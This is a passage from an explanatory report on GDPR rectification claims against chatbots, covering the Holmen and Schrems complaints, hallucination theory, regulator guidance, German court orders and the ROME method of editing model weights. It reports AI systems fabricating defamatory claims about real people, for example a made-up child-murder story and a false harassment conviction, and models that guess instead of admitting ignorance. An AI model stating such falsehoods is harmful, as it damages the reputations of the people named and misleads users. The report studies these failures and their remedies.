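# Can a specific false belief be reliably removed from a trained language model?

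## How a model comes to say something false about a person

A large language model is a computer program that produces text, and chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT run on these models. Sometimes the text contains a false statement about a real person, such as a wrong birth date or a crime that never happened. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to have inaccurate personal data corrected (rectification), and a few people have demanded that chatbot makers correct what their products produce about them. Complying is partly a technical problem, because the company would have to change what a model produces about one person, however users phrase their questions, without changing anything else in the model. How hard that is depends a good deal on how the false statement arose.

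### Two complaints

Two of these demands reached regulators through noyb, a privacy group in Vienna founded by the lawyer and activist Max Schrems. The group filed the first with the Austrian data protection authority on 29 April 2024, on behalf of an unnamed public figure. Meyer (2024), in the Fortune newsletter *Meta archnemesis turns his attention to OpenAI’s ‘hallucinations’*, identified the man as Schrems, who had confirmed it. When users asked for his birthday, ChatGPT repeatedly gave a wrong date. Schrems asked OpenAI to correct or erase it. According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), the company refused, saying it could not correct the data and could block answers to prompts containing his name only by blocking all information about him. Schrems had also asked what data OpenAI held on him and where it came from, and OpenAI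 disclosed neither. In June, after the complaint, OpenAI sent a fuller reply, which noyb described in its case log, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, as apparently still incomplete.

Arve Hjalmar Holmen is a private citizen of Norway who has never been accused of a crime. In August 2024 he typed "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?" into ChatGPT. The answer said he was a man from Trondheim who was serving 21 years for murdering two of his sons and trying to murder the third. It said the two boys, aged 7 and 10, were found dead in a pond near their home in December 2020. The crime was invented, but Holmen does come from Trondheim and has three sons, and the age gap between the boys in the story was close to the gap between two of his own.

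Holmen wrote to OpenAI and received what noyb (2025) called a "template-answer" in the complaint it then filed for him. The complaint, filed with the Norwegian authority on 20 March 2025, asked it to order OpenAI to delete the defamatory output and "fine-tune" its model to produce accurate results about Holmen. It also requested a temporary limit on the processing of his data and suggested a fine. OpenAI said that it was still reviewing the complaint, and that the complaint concerned a version of ChatGPT that had since gained online search (BBC, *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*). In the autumn of 2026, noyb still listed both Holmen's case and the older one as pending in its overview *Artificial Intelligence*.

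One man asked to have a date corrected or erased, and the other asked for a particular technical operation on a model. Understanding what either request would involve requires a rough idea of how a language model works.

### Weights, sampling and the system around the model

A model consists of a long list of numbers, called weights, and a fixed recipe for calculating with them. Kimi K3, a large recent model, has 2.8 trillion weights, of which an estimated 50 billion are used to produce any one piece of text, according to *Kimi K3 Redraws the Open Frontier, Muse Spark 1.1 Undercuts Competitors*. The list contains no sentences about Holmen or anyone else, and each weight can affect text on many subjects.

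The calculation starts from the text so far, cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From these it yields a probability for every token that could come next. The program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the calculation again. A whole answer $x_1, \dots, x_n$ to a question $c$ therefore has the probability

$$p(x_1 \mid c)\; p(x_2 \mid c, x_1) \cdots p(x_n \mid c, x_1, \dots, x_{n-1}).$$

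Drawing tokens this way is called sampling, and it is why the same question can get different answers. It also helps explain how a story like Holmen's might build up. Sampling does not involve looking up facts about the man, and each token depends on the ones before it. Once the model has produced the words "gained attention due to a tragic event", the likely continuations are details found in news reports of tragedies, such as a place, ages, a month, a trial and a sentence.

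The weights start out arbitrary and are set by training. The training program checks the probability the model gives to each next token in a passage of real text, then shifts the weights slightly to raise that probability. Over a vast amount of text, the program minimizes the average of $-\log p(x)$, which is large when the model gives the real text a low probability. As OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out, the statements in the training text carry no true-or-false labels, so a false sentence moves the weights in the same way as a true one.

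Developers call this long first stage pretraining, and its product a base model. Further training turns the base model into something that answers questions and follows instructions. Fine-tuning means any such further training on a smaller set of texts, which is what noyb wants for Holmen. OpenAI might write several hundred questions about him with acceptable answers and train the model on those. This would nudge the weights as before, making the acceptable answers more probable, but no step would find and delete the old story.

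ChatGPT consists of a model and the system OpenAI has built around it, which includes standing instructions that the user does not see, a web search, and filters that stop certain answers. A change to the instructions, search or filters can alter what a user reads without changing the model's weights. The name block that OpenAI described to Schrems and the search function it pointed to in Holmen's case are both changes of this kind. noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) acknowledges that ChatGPT stopped calling Holmen a murderer once it began searching the web for information about people, but the group worries that the false information may still be in the model.

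### Three origins of a false statement

Some false statements come from errors in the training text, which includes web pages and old news stories. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) lists "garbage in, garbage out" among the causes of model error, since base models have been shown to repeat mistakes they were trained on. Later training reduces some of these mistakes, mostly common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, but it is unlikely to correct a wrong birth date for one Austrian lawyer.

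Other false statements appear nowhere in the training text. The model makes them up, and this report calls them fabrications. (The industry's term, hallucination, also covers copied errors.) Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, set out to show why models would fabricate even if every sentence in the training text were true.

Their argument starts from an easier task than writing: given a statement, judge whether it is valid. Any model can serve as a judge of this kind. One counts a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold, and as an error otherwise. Let $\mathcal{V}$ be the set of valid statements and $\mathcal{E}$ the set of plausible wrong ones, and set the threshold at $1/|\mathcal{E}|$. Test the judge on a half-and-half mixture of true training statements and random errors, and call its failure rate $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ (for "is it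 valid"). The share of errors in what the model itself generates then satisfies

$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta.$$

For birthdays the middle term is tiny, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, $\delta$, is the difference between the share of the model's output and the share of the training text that lie above the threshold. Pretraining pushes $\delta$ toward zero, because a model with a large $\delta$ could lower its training loss by simply rescaling its probabilities. That leaves the first term. If a model cannot tell right birthdays from wrong ones, it classifies them little better than chance, so $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is near one half and nearly every birthday it generates is wrong.

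A model that has processed enough text learns to spell because spelling follows patterns, but no pattern can help it tell a correct birthday from a wrong one. OpenAI compares the problem to sorting photographs of pets by the pet's birthday, a task at which any program would fail, however good it was. A model can get such a fact right only if it has seen it often enough, which is why models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong. Kalai and colleagues derive a minimum error rate from birthdays that appear only once in the training text, perhaps in an obituary. If 20 percent of the birthday facts in that text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20 percent of birthday facts wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who estimated the chance of seeing something new from the share of things seen only once so far. The exact theorem subtracts some corrections from the 20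 percent, and with a billion training examples, those that depend on the counts total roughly one percentage point.

This fits Holmen's situation well, since noyb describes him as a "regular person" with no public profile. But the theorem concerns averages over a class of arbitrary facts and cannot show that any particular answer was a fabrication. Its definition of a fact is also loose. *Innovation* (2026), a follow-up to an earlier version of the theory by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, explains that the earlier version counts a statement as a fact if the source of the training documents could contain it, whether or not it is true. A libel that circulated widely enough would count as a fact. The theorem therefore explains falsehoods that a model invents, but not those it copies, which fall under the "garbage in" heading.

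A model could avoid all of this by answering "I don't know", and Kalai and colleagues say that fabrication is inevitable only for base models. They blame its persistence on the way developers grade models. If a right answer scores one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" score zero, a random guess at a birthday is worth 1/365 of a point on average, while declining is worth nothing. Of ten widely used tests they examined, nine give no credit for declining. In OpenAI's figures for a test of short factual questions, its older model o4-mini declined 1 percent of the time, got 24 percent right and got 75 percent wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52 percent of the time, got 22 percent right and got 26 percent wrong, so its accuracy was slightly lower even though it made far fewer errors. Kalai and colleagues propose subtracting points for errors. With a penalty of nine points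 for each mistake, guessing raises a model's expected score only if the model is more than 90 percent likely to be right.

Models have since become less prone to hallucination. When the testing firm Artificial Analysis launched *AA-Omniscience*, a test of knowledge and hallucination, in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly. A year later, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had a hallucination rate of 4.2 percent on the revised test (Voss, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*). The two results do not give a rate of progress, because they use different measures and Artificial Analysis removed questions in between that had become too easy. A model with a low average rate can also still make false claims about the person who complained.

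The third origin is web search. The system fetches pages and places their text before the question, and the model answers from both. The page may be wrong, or the model may garble a correct one, for example by merging two people with the same name. Either way, the falsehood may not have been in the weights beforehand, and changing the weights will not correct the page. In May 2026 a Munich court held Google directly liable for false statements in its AI-written search summaries. Voss reports that the court treated them as the company's "own statement". Search often helps, as it did for Holmen, but Kalai and colleagues caution that the usual grading in training still rewards guessing when a search turns up nothing conclusive.

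### What asking again can show

An outsider cannot inspect the training text, but can repeat the question to help tell whether a false answer was made up or learned. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. Three attempts gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, while the real date is in autumn. Answers that change each time suggest fabrication, since a model that spreads its probability evenly over the year will give three different dates more than 99 percent of the time. A stable wrong answer suggests something the model has learned, since a model that gives one date a probability of 95 percent will repeat it in about 19 answers out of 20.

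Holmen's case looks more like fabrication on this test. The group told the BBC that he had made a number of searches that day, one of them with his brother's name, and that they produced "multiple different stories that were all incorrect". It also acknowledged that the earlier searches could have influenced the answer about his children. This weakens the evidence, because the model calculates its answer from the whole conversation so far. A test without this problem would start a new conversation for every attempt. The evidence about Schrems is weaker still, because a date that was "repeatedly" wrong could be one learned date or a new fabrication each time.

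Even a clean test can fail to distinguish a false belief from a guess. Some systems always or nearly always pick the most probable token, so a guess with a probability of 3 percent can come back every time and look like a firm belief. A model may also tend to guess a particular date, such as 1 January, that no text ever linked to the person. But a falsehood that appeared once in the training data may show up in only a fraction of the answers and look like noise. Web search adds more variation, since pages change. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Its report *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes accurate answers to many of the 22 questions it analyzed, along with outdated information presented as current and a few clear inconsistencies. An outsider cannot easily tell whether an inconsistency came from the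 sampling, the search results or an update to the model. Switching search off helps where the provider allows it, as OpenAI did when it tested its own models for *Introducing SimpleQA*.

Repetition does not explain the true details in Holmen's story either. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's bizarre child murder claims about Arve Hjalmar Holmen* says it is unclear how the answer came about. The town and the three sons may have come from a small piece of training text or from something typed earlier. Trondheim may also have been a lucky guess, since it is a large city and Holmen's name is Norwegian. Only OpenAI could check its training data and logs, and noyb told the BBC that the company does not answer access requests.

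### False beliefs, suppression and removal

Here, a model has a false belief if it has a lasting tendency to state and use a false claim across many questions, whether or not the model is conscious. A model with the false belief that Holmen is a murderer would say so when a user asked who he is, and the belief would also affect its answer when a user asked whether to hire him. A single false answer is not enough to establish that a model has such a belief.

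A correction is any change to the model, or to the system around it, that aims to stop the false claim and replace it with a true one if there is one. The result is suppression if the old claim no longer appears in ordinary answers but someone can still recover it from the model. The result is removal if the old claim is no easier to recover than from a model that never held it. Kleanthi Sardeli, a lawyer at noyb, made much the same distinction when she objected that companies cannot just "hide" false information while still processing it internally.

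These definitions suit a learned falsehood. If many web pages gave Schrems the wrong birthday, training on them left a trace in the weights, and one can ask whether a correction has erased it. A fabrication may have no such trace to erase. heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* notes that a chatbot can give false information about a person that isn't stored anywhere. The murder story may have come from general patterns, such as how Norwegian names look, how short biographies begin, and how newspapers report the death of children. No developer would want to delete those patterns, because thousands of legitimate answers depend on them.

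The comparison in the definition of removal also doesn't help here, because a model can produce a claim it never learned. A model trained on no text about Holmen might still produce the story that he killed his sons, or a different one next week. noyb holds that only retraining the entire model could make him sure that the output is gone. Retraining would remove a learned claim if the developer first took the claim out of the data, but a new model that guesses about unfamiliar names would guess about Holmen too.

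A model that declines to answer when it has no reliable information about a name would probably help Arve Hjalmar Holmen. For Schrems, there is a true birth date for OpenAI to put in place of the false one. Holmen had no public life, so the accurate answer to "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?" was, at least in August 2024, that the model had no reliable information about him. Newspapers have since printed the murder story to report that it is false, so any later model trained on those articles will have his name beside that story in its training data.

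## What the law requires when a model is wrong about a person

Four provisions of the GDPR are relevant to what Schrems and Holmen asked for. They bind the controller, which is whoever decides why and how to process someone's personal data. Article 5(1)(d), the accuracy principle, requires controllers to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay. Article 16 gives people the right to have inaccurate data about them corrected. Article 17 gives them a right to erasure in some situations, such as when the controller had no legal ground to process the data. Article 19 requires a controller that has corrected or erased data to notify everyone it disclosed the data to, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort.

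With a customer database, a clerk can meet these duties by finding the record, changing the date and emailing the firms that received a copy. A language model has no such record, and lawyers disagree about whether the GDPR applies to its weights.

### Whether a model contains personal data

Under the GDPR, personal data is any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Nobody seriously disputes that training text from the web contains plenty of it. The main dispute is whether the weights contain any. If they don't, the GDPR gives nobody a right to have them changed, and it would apply only to the company's training text and perhaps to the model's output.

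Hamburg's data protection authority defended this position in a July 2024 discussion paper. In *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era* (2024), Reuben Binns, a computer scientist at Oxford, and Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle, summarize three of its arguments and reject them. The first is that a model contains only fragments of language, such as "M", "ia" and "Mü", and no sentences such as "Mia Müller has lied". The second is that training turns text into abstract mathematical representations that no longer refer to specific people. The third is that if "Mü" and "ller" often occur together, that is a pattern in the German language, not information about a woman called Mia Müller.

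Binns and Edwards reply that many tokens are whole names. GPT-4 has single tokens for "Müller", "Obama" and "Trump". More importantly, a model's representation of a token depends on the tokens around it, so "Müller" gets different numbers after "Thomas" than after "Gerd", the first names of two famous footballers. As for abstraction, encrypted text is also unreadable to humans, but it is still personal data when held by a company that has the key. And some patterns in language do carry information about a person. For example, the words "2008 US Presidential Election winner" often come just before "Obama".

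Binns and Edwards concede that the Hamburg argument may well be correct for people with no online presence. Suppose the training text mentions no Mia Müller, and the model has only learned that people called Mia and people called Müller are described as liars more often than others. Then the sentence "Mia Müller has lied" refers to nobody, even if real Mia Müllers exist. Holmen is close to that case, though the true details in ChatGPT's answer may have come from training text about him.

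The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, addressed the question in December 2024 at Ireland's request. Under its Opinion 28/2024, a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training text or obtain it by querying the model. The French authority, the CNIL, applies this test to large language models and concludes that they generally contain personal data, because they can provide information about real people, especially public figures. For the big chatbots, this largely contradicts the Hamburg position.

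However, the Board's test is for data that came from the training text, and a fabrication did not. Jansen and Meyerdierks (2026) start from this difference in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*. They say that whether a made-up statement about an identifiable person is personal data depends on whether it appears fictional or factual. A user who asks for a crime story with a named neighbour as the villain would presumably get fiction. The answer Holmen got read like a short biography, so his case seems to fall on the factual side.

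It is therefore possible that the murder story was personal data when it appeared on Holmen's screen, but that the weights that produced it contained no personal data about him. The accuracy principle would then apply to the answer, but OpenAI would have no stored item to rectify.

### The French guidance

CNIL's *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026) sets out what a developer should do when it receives a request. The guidance does not bind the Irish authority, which is handling both noyb complaints, but it is specific enough to apply to them.

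The developer should first tell the person whether it takes the request to be about the training data or the model. Correcting a dataset doesn't change a model already trained on it.

Next, the developer has to find the person's data. If it still has its training data, it can search there, then check whether the model has retained what turns up. It has no duty to keep names or an index solely to answer requests, and it may reply that it cannot identify the person. But it must then, if possible, let the person help, for instance by supplying the addresses of web pages or the prompts that bring up the data. Holmen could have supplied the question he typed. For generative models, the CNIL recommends setting up a standing procedure for querying the model with a list of carefully selected prompts.

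The CNIL cautions that a model's answer to a prompt can also be made up, or come from a web search or an attached database. If the database belongs to another company, the person's request should go to that company. If tests find no sign that the model has retained information about the person but cannot rule it out, the developer should say so.

The CNIL considers retraining the most effective remedy, since it corrects or erases data "at the heart of the model". The developer changes the training data first and then trains again, and it may save up requests and handle them in one periodic retraining. It must normally respond within a month, but can take two months more if the requests are complex or numerous, as long as it informs the person. If it cannot retrain within that time, it can filter the system's output until the next training. After retraining, the developer must give its users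 the updated version, if necessary by requiring them in their contracts to keep up to date, and should encourage anyone with an old version to delete it. Passing on the correction in this way is roughly what Article 19 requires for a model. It is less clear whether the article also obliges OpenAI to contact users who read a false answer, and the CNIL does not discuss this.

If retraining is disproportionate, whether temporarily or permanently, the CNIL recommends other measures, particularly filters, provided the developer can demonstrate that they are effective and robust. Unless the product is meant to produce personal data, the CNIL prefers general rules that detect such data in answers and replace it with pseudonyms. It favors these over a blacklist of people who have complained, partly because an outsider who notices that a chatbot behaves oddly around certain names can work out who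 objected.

The CNIL acknowledges that a filter deletes nothing from the model. But it is willing to accept suppression where removal would cost too much, which is what noyb's lawyer Sardeli objected to.

### How much cost should count

The CNIL decides what is disproportionate by weighing the sensitivity of the data and the risk to the person against the feasibility and cost of the remedy for the company. In one of its examples, a public figure asks to be erased from a large language model that properly informs users about the functions of public figures. Retraining would be very expensive, so the company may in principle refuse. In another, an insurance model trained on real cases reveals the financial settlement of someone's claim, and the company must in principle propose a solution.

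Both examples involve true information. The CNIL does mention false statements when it illustrates serious harm, citing people whom a model wrongly accuses of a crime or describes as dead, but it does not say what a company must do for them. The harm to Holmen would rank as very serious, but retraining, the remedy the CNIL ranks first, might not stop a fabrication. Schrems is a public figure whose complaint concerns a birthday, so the harm to him would rank as minor, although the correction he wants is easy to specify. The CNIL also warns companies that they may later have to grant requests they can refuse today, if techniques for changing models improve.

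noyb's complaints rest on a stricter view, in which the technology has to meet the law. A company that processes data about people must keep it accurate, down to a birthday, and if its product cannot do that, the product is unlawful. In its page on the Holmen case, noyb describes the defamatory output itself as a violation of the accuracy principle, whatever the cause. It also resists attempts to soften the law for the industry's sake. In *AI: EU Member States plan “digital expropriation” of Europeans* (2026), noyb attacked a leaked proposal from the Irish presidency of the EU Council, which in its view would rank AI companies' interest in profit above fundamental rights.

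Both sides can find support in the GDPR. Article 5(1)(d) requires "every reasonable step", which suggests that companies need not take unreasonable ones. Article 16 gives people a right to rectification without that qualification. There is also a practical argument for strictness, since a company that has to make only feasible corrections has little reason to develop better ways of making them.

Binns and Edwards propose a proportionality test, but they do not take the opposite side from noyb by arguing that legal duties should simply be reduced to suit the technology. They consider disclaimers inadequate and name filters ineffective, and they believe companies could find subtler tools than retraining "if the will is there". Their test is for cases where no company can satisfy every request robustly without severely degrading the model. Regulators would then rank requests by the severity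 of the violation or the harm. There could be many, since Google handled about three million requests to remove search results in the first five years of the "right to be forgotten". Binns and Edwards would also consider the environmental impact of retraining and the public's interest in having useful models.

A clickbait website called Binns a professor at Cambridge and printed a quotation attributed to him about robots and emotions, which he does not recall giving. He suspects that a language model wrote it. Under the test he proposes, his request would probably rank well below Holmen's.

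This seems a sensible way to set priorities but a weaker reading of Article 16, which does not limit the right to people who have suffered serious harm. It also requires someone other than the company to judge what is feasible. A regulator would need to test OpenAI's claim that it could not correct Schrems's birthday before giving that claim any weight.

### What a robust filter would be

The CNIL explains "robust" as meaning that the filters "cannot be circumvented". No filter meets that standard if it is taken literally. Binns and Edwards point out that one can check a traditional database by trying every possible query, but a chatbot accepts any text, and a small change in the question can lead to a very different answer.

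Alexander Hanff, a privacy advocate, found in 2023 that ChatGPT was generating false statements that he had died. He asked OpenAI to erase his data, and by his account the company put a filter on his name. Hanff considered this inadequate and demanded that OpenAI delete GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, along with all training data about him. OpenAI does not appear to have done so.

A filter of this kind for Holmen might look for the exact words "Arve Hjalmar Holmen". It would miss a misspelled name or a question about "the father from Trondheim whose sons were found in a pond". It might also block a request to summarize a news article about Holmen's complaint. A looser filter would catch more of the questions that could bring up the false story, but it would also block more harmless requests.

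The CNIL can hardly have meant the word literally, since it recommends filters while calling today's solutions imperfect. A weaker reading would require that ordinary users not encounter the false claim, however they phrase their questions and in any language. A stricter one would require that even someone deliberately trying to extract the claim fail, given a stated amount of time and skill.

The appropriate reading depends on the harm. An employer who looks up Holmen will type his name and perhaps a follow-up question, and will not try to trick the chatbot. Someone who tricks it into repeating the murder story probably already knows the story is false, so the weaker reading is mostly enough to protect Holmen's reputation. The insurance customer in the CNIL's example needs the stricter reading, because the settlement figure is true and a curious person may go to some trouble to get it.

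Even a very good filter works only in the systems that install it, so another company that builds on the same model has to install it too. The CNIL makes the developer responsible for ensuring that this happens, but a developer that publishes its weights for anyone to download has no practical way to do so. A filter that only blocks answers also does not rectify the error, because it would stop the system from giving the wrong birthday for Schrems without making it give the right one.

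### The enforcement record

The Italian data protection authority acted first, ordering a block on ChatGPT on 30 March 2023, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* (2026). Binns and Edwards list inaccurate personal data among the authority's reasons. The block was brief. In November 2024, the authority fined OpenAI 15 million euros and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media.

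On 18 March 2026 the Court of Rome annulled the whole decision. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026) explains that OpenAI had raised ten objections and that the court decided the case on the first alone, which concerned jurisdiction. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company with an establishment in an EU country deals mainly with that country's authority on cross-border matters. Ireland recognized OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as such an establishment in February 2024, nine months before the Italian decision. The Italian authority argued that it could still punish infringements that had ended by then. The court disagreed and held that Italy should have handed the case to Ireland.

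The court did not examine whether OpenAI had broken the law. The fine would have done little to help Schrems or Holmen even if the court had upheld it. The law firm lists breaches concerning the legal basis for training, transparency, age checks, a data leak and the failure to carry out an earlier order, but none concerning accuracy.

Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) calls the Italian decision the only final GDPR enforcement action in Europe over the launch of generative AI. Other authorities opened cases in 2023, including one in Poland after the security researcher Lukasz Olejnik complained about made-up biographical details. None of these cases had led to a final decision by March 2026. Informal pressure achieved more. Within weeks of the Italian block, OpenAI introduced a privacy notice, a way to opt out of training, and age checks.

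Ireland's Data Protection Commission now has both noyb complaints. noyb had asked the Austrian authority to keep the first one and not to apply the one-stop shop, but in September 2024 the authority concluded that the case was not its alone to decide. noyb's log for that case ends in January 2025, when the Irish authority passed it to a complaint-handling unit. Norway's authority had handed over the second, the Holmen complaint, by the end of June 2025, and in October 2026 Jansen and Meyerdierks still described it as being with the Irish authority. No decision on either complaint appears to have been published since.

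The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation*, published in September 2026, describes its supervision of AI. The chapter of observations on AI has sections on transparency, legal basis, the right to object, data minimisation, children and automated decisions, but none on accuracy or rectification. This omission is only weak evidence about the two complaints, because the report covers voluntary talks with companies before they launch products, not formal inquiries.

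The Irish authority has closed one complaint about ChatGPT that shows how hard it can be to find a person in the training data. In June 2023 someone in the Netherlands asked OpenAI for a copy of all their personal data that it had used to train its models. Dissatisfied with the reply, they complained to the Dutch authority, which passed the case to Ireland. According to the Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025), OpenAI explained that its training data is unstructured and has no index, like a search engine's, for identifying data about specific individuals. It could search for an identifier such as an email address, but this would not find every mention of a person. It had searched for the complainant's email address, found nothing, and promised to filter their verified personal data out of future training.

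The complainant had already written that they were still dissatisfied. The Irish authority asked them to get in touch if they still objected after OpenAI's last letter, heard nothing, and in the spring of 2025 treated the complaint as amicably resolved and withdrawn. So nobody ruled on whether an email search is good enough. An email search would not be enough for Holmen, who would want to know whether any page in the training data links his name to Trondheim or to three sons. OpenAI could presumably search for his full name, since it is rare, but would miss pages that mention him less directly.

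### Court orders against repetition

German civil courts have moved much faster. Since 2025, at least three have issued interim orders, in urgent proceedings, that require companies to stop spreading false statements an AI system produced. All three relied on the right of personality, which protects reputation under German civil law, rather than on the GDPR.

In August 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, replied to a user on X with a list of German organizations that supposedly depended on state money. The list included Campact, a campaigning association that denies receiving any. On 23 September the Hamburg regional court prohibited the statement and threatened a fine of up to 250,000 euros for each violation, in LG Hamburg (2025). The court did not accept that readers discount what a chatbot writes, because Grok itself advertised its answers as based on facts. It found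 that xAI had adopted the answer by presenting it on its own account. According to heise online's *LG Hamburg*, xAI must ensure that its AI no longer makes the claim.

In May 2026, a Munich court ruled against Google over search summaries that linked two publishers to "subscription traps" and other dubious practices, which the cited web pages attributed to different companies. Google argued that users could follow the links and check. The court held that whoever makes a false statement is not excused because others can check it, and that Google could itself compare its summaries with the pages behind them (LG München I, 2026). In a 2009 case that Binns and Edwards discuss, an English judge had come to the opposite conclusion. He held that Google was not the publisher of the automatic snippets in its search results, partly because it could not "merely press a button" to keep the offending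 words from coming back. In the Munich case, a search eight days after the publishers' first warning letter still produced much the same text. Later summaries warned users not to confuse the publisher with the dubious firm.

Only the third order concerns an individual. In August 2026 a colleague told a former chief physician what Google's AI Mode produced for his name and the German word for "suspended from work". Schebitz (2026) reports in *Google haftet für KI-Falschaussagen* that the text said he had harassed his secretary on a business trip, lost his post and received a suspended sentence for sexual coercion. The system had apparently confused him with another former senior employee of the same hospital. None of the newspaper articles it linked to named him.

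He wrote to Google the same day, and Google replied that it would take no action. A lawyer's letter in September did not help either, and searches with other terms brought up similar texts. On 24 September, less than four weeks after the colleague's tip, the regional court in Aachen prohibited the three versions of the text he had challenged. *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026) reports that the judges thought a check would have been easy, because Google would have found that the statements were false if it had put the doctor's objections to its own AI.

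These orders concern what users read. Google and xAI can comply by adding a filter, changing the search function or changing the weights, and they risk a fine if the prohibited statement appears again. Complainants therefore don't have to argue about whether weights contain personal data. However, compliance doesn't show whether the claim is still in the model.

The Munich and Aachen courts' reasoning might not fully apply to Holmen's case. Both courts relied on Google's ability to compare an answer with its sources, and the answer about Holmen came from a version of ChatGPT that could not yet search the web. The Hamburg court needed no such comparison, because Campact had denied the claim and xAI had offered no evidence that it was true.

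## How one fact can be changed in a model's weights

The German court orders let the company choose how to make a false statement disappear. In Holmen's case, noyb asked for a change to the model itself. Knowledge editing means changing a chosen fact in a trained model without retraining it from scratch. Some methods directly calculate a change to particular weights, while others train the model further on texts written for the purpose.

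### Keys and values

A language model consists of a stack of layers. GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI model used in much of this research, has 48. For every token in the text, the model keeps a vector (a long list of numbers), and each layer adds to it in two steps. The first step, attention, brings in information from earlier tokens. The second step, a small network called an MLP, works on each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model uses the final token's vector to compute the probabilities for the next token.

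Direct editing targets the MLP. The MLP multiplies the token's vector by one matrix of weights and applies a simple nonlinear function to get a new vector $k$. It then multiplies $k$ by a second matrix $W$ and adds the result, $v = Wk$, to the token's vector. One can think of $W$ as a memory, with $k$ as the key and $v$ as the value stored under it. For example, when the model reaches the end of the name in "The Space Needle is in downtown", the key represents the Space Needle and the value carries information about it, including its link to Seattle. Attention in later layers copies this information to the end of the sentence, where the model produces "Seattle".

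Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) supported this picture in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, using a procedure called causal tracing. They ran GPT-2 XL on 1,000 facts that it completed correctly, and the right answer had an average probability of 27 percent. When they added random noise to the subject's name, the probability fell to about 8.5 percent. They then kept the noise but restored a single internal vector from the first run, and measured how much the probability recovered. Vectors near the end of the sentence had an effect, as expected. The most influential of the other vectors were in the middle layers at the last token of the name. Restoring MLP outputs there raised the probability by up to 6.6 percentage points on average, compared with only 1.6 for attention outputs.

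This picture is simplified, because the last token of a name does not always matter most. The trace for the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric did not depend on "Electric", and the trace for the place where Madame de Montesson died depended mainly on "Madame". But the last token had the strongest effect on average, so an editor would probably start with the key at the last token of "Holmen".

### The ROME update

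Meng and colleagues based an editing method called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) on this key-value picture. It aims to make one key produce a new value while changing the values produced by all other keys as little as possible.

Let the columns of a matrix $K$ be the keys the layer has learned, and let the columns of $V$ be their values. Assume that training made $W$ the best least-squares fit, meaning that it minimizes $\|WK - V\|^2$. Such a fit satisfies $WKK^T = VK^T$, where $T$ turns rows into columns. The edited matrix should minimize the same error subject to one extra condition, $W_{\text{new}}k_* = v_*$, where $k_*$ is the key for the subject and $v_*$ is the new value. The standard method for such problems, Lagrange multipliers, gives

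$$W_{\text{new}}KK^T = VK^T + \Lambda k_*^T,$$

where $\Lambda$ is a vector still to be determined. Write $C$ for $KK^T$ and subtract the equation for the old matrix. What remains is $(W_{\text{new}} - W)\,C = \Lambda k_*^T$, so the change to the weights is $\Lambda(C^{-1}k_*)^T$. The extra condition then fixes $\Lambda$, and the result is

$$W_{\text{new}} = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^T}{(C^{-1}k_*)^T k_*}.$$

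The vector $v_* - Wk_*$ is the difference between the value the editor wants and the value the layer produces now. The row vector $(C^{-1}k_*)^T$ determines how much of that difference each key receives. $C$ records which directions keys commonly point in, and its inverse gives those directions less weight. The denominator is a number that scales the change so that the edited key gets exactly $v_*$. The change is called "rank-one" because it is one column vector multiplied by one row vector.

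Nobody has a list of all the keys a layer has learned, so ROME estimates $C$ from a sample of Wikipedia text. To obtain $k_*$, it runs the model on the subject's name after each of 50 short random texts and averages the keys at the last token of the name. To find $v_*$, it searches for a vector that makes the model give the new answer when it replaces the MLP's output at that token. The search also penalizes vectors that change how the model completes "The Space Needle is a", so that the model still treats the Space Needle as a tower after the edit moves it to Paris. Only the final step, applying the formula above, changes the weights.

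The formula works whether or not the layer stores the old claim. $Wk_*$ is the layer's output for that name, whether that output comes from a thousand web pages or from general patterns. ROME can therefore write a new association for someone the model has learned nothing about.

### Why paraphrases and namesakes are linked

The effect on other keys is easiest to see in a simplified case. Let $C$ be the identity matrix, which leaves every vector as it is, and let all keys have length one. The denominator is then 1, and for any key $k$ the edited layer produces

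$$W_{\text{new}}k = Wk + (v_* - Wk_*)\,(k_*^T k).$$

For vectors of length one, $k_*^T k$ is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Suppose OpenAI edits the key for Arve Hjalmar Holmen. If a reworded question about him produces a key that has a cosine of 0.9 with the edited one, that key receives 90 percent of the change. A key for another man called Holmen with a cosine of 0.7 would receive 70 percent, and a key at right angles, perhaps for a city in Brazil, would receive none.

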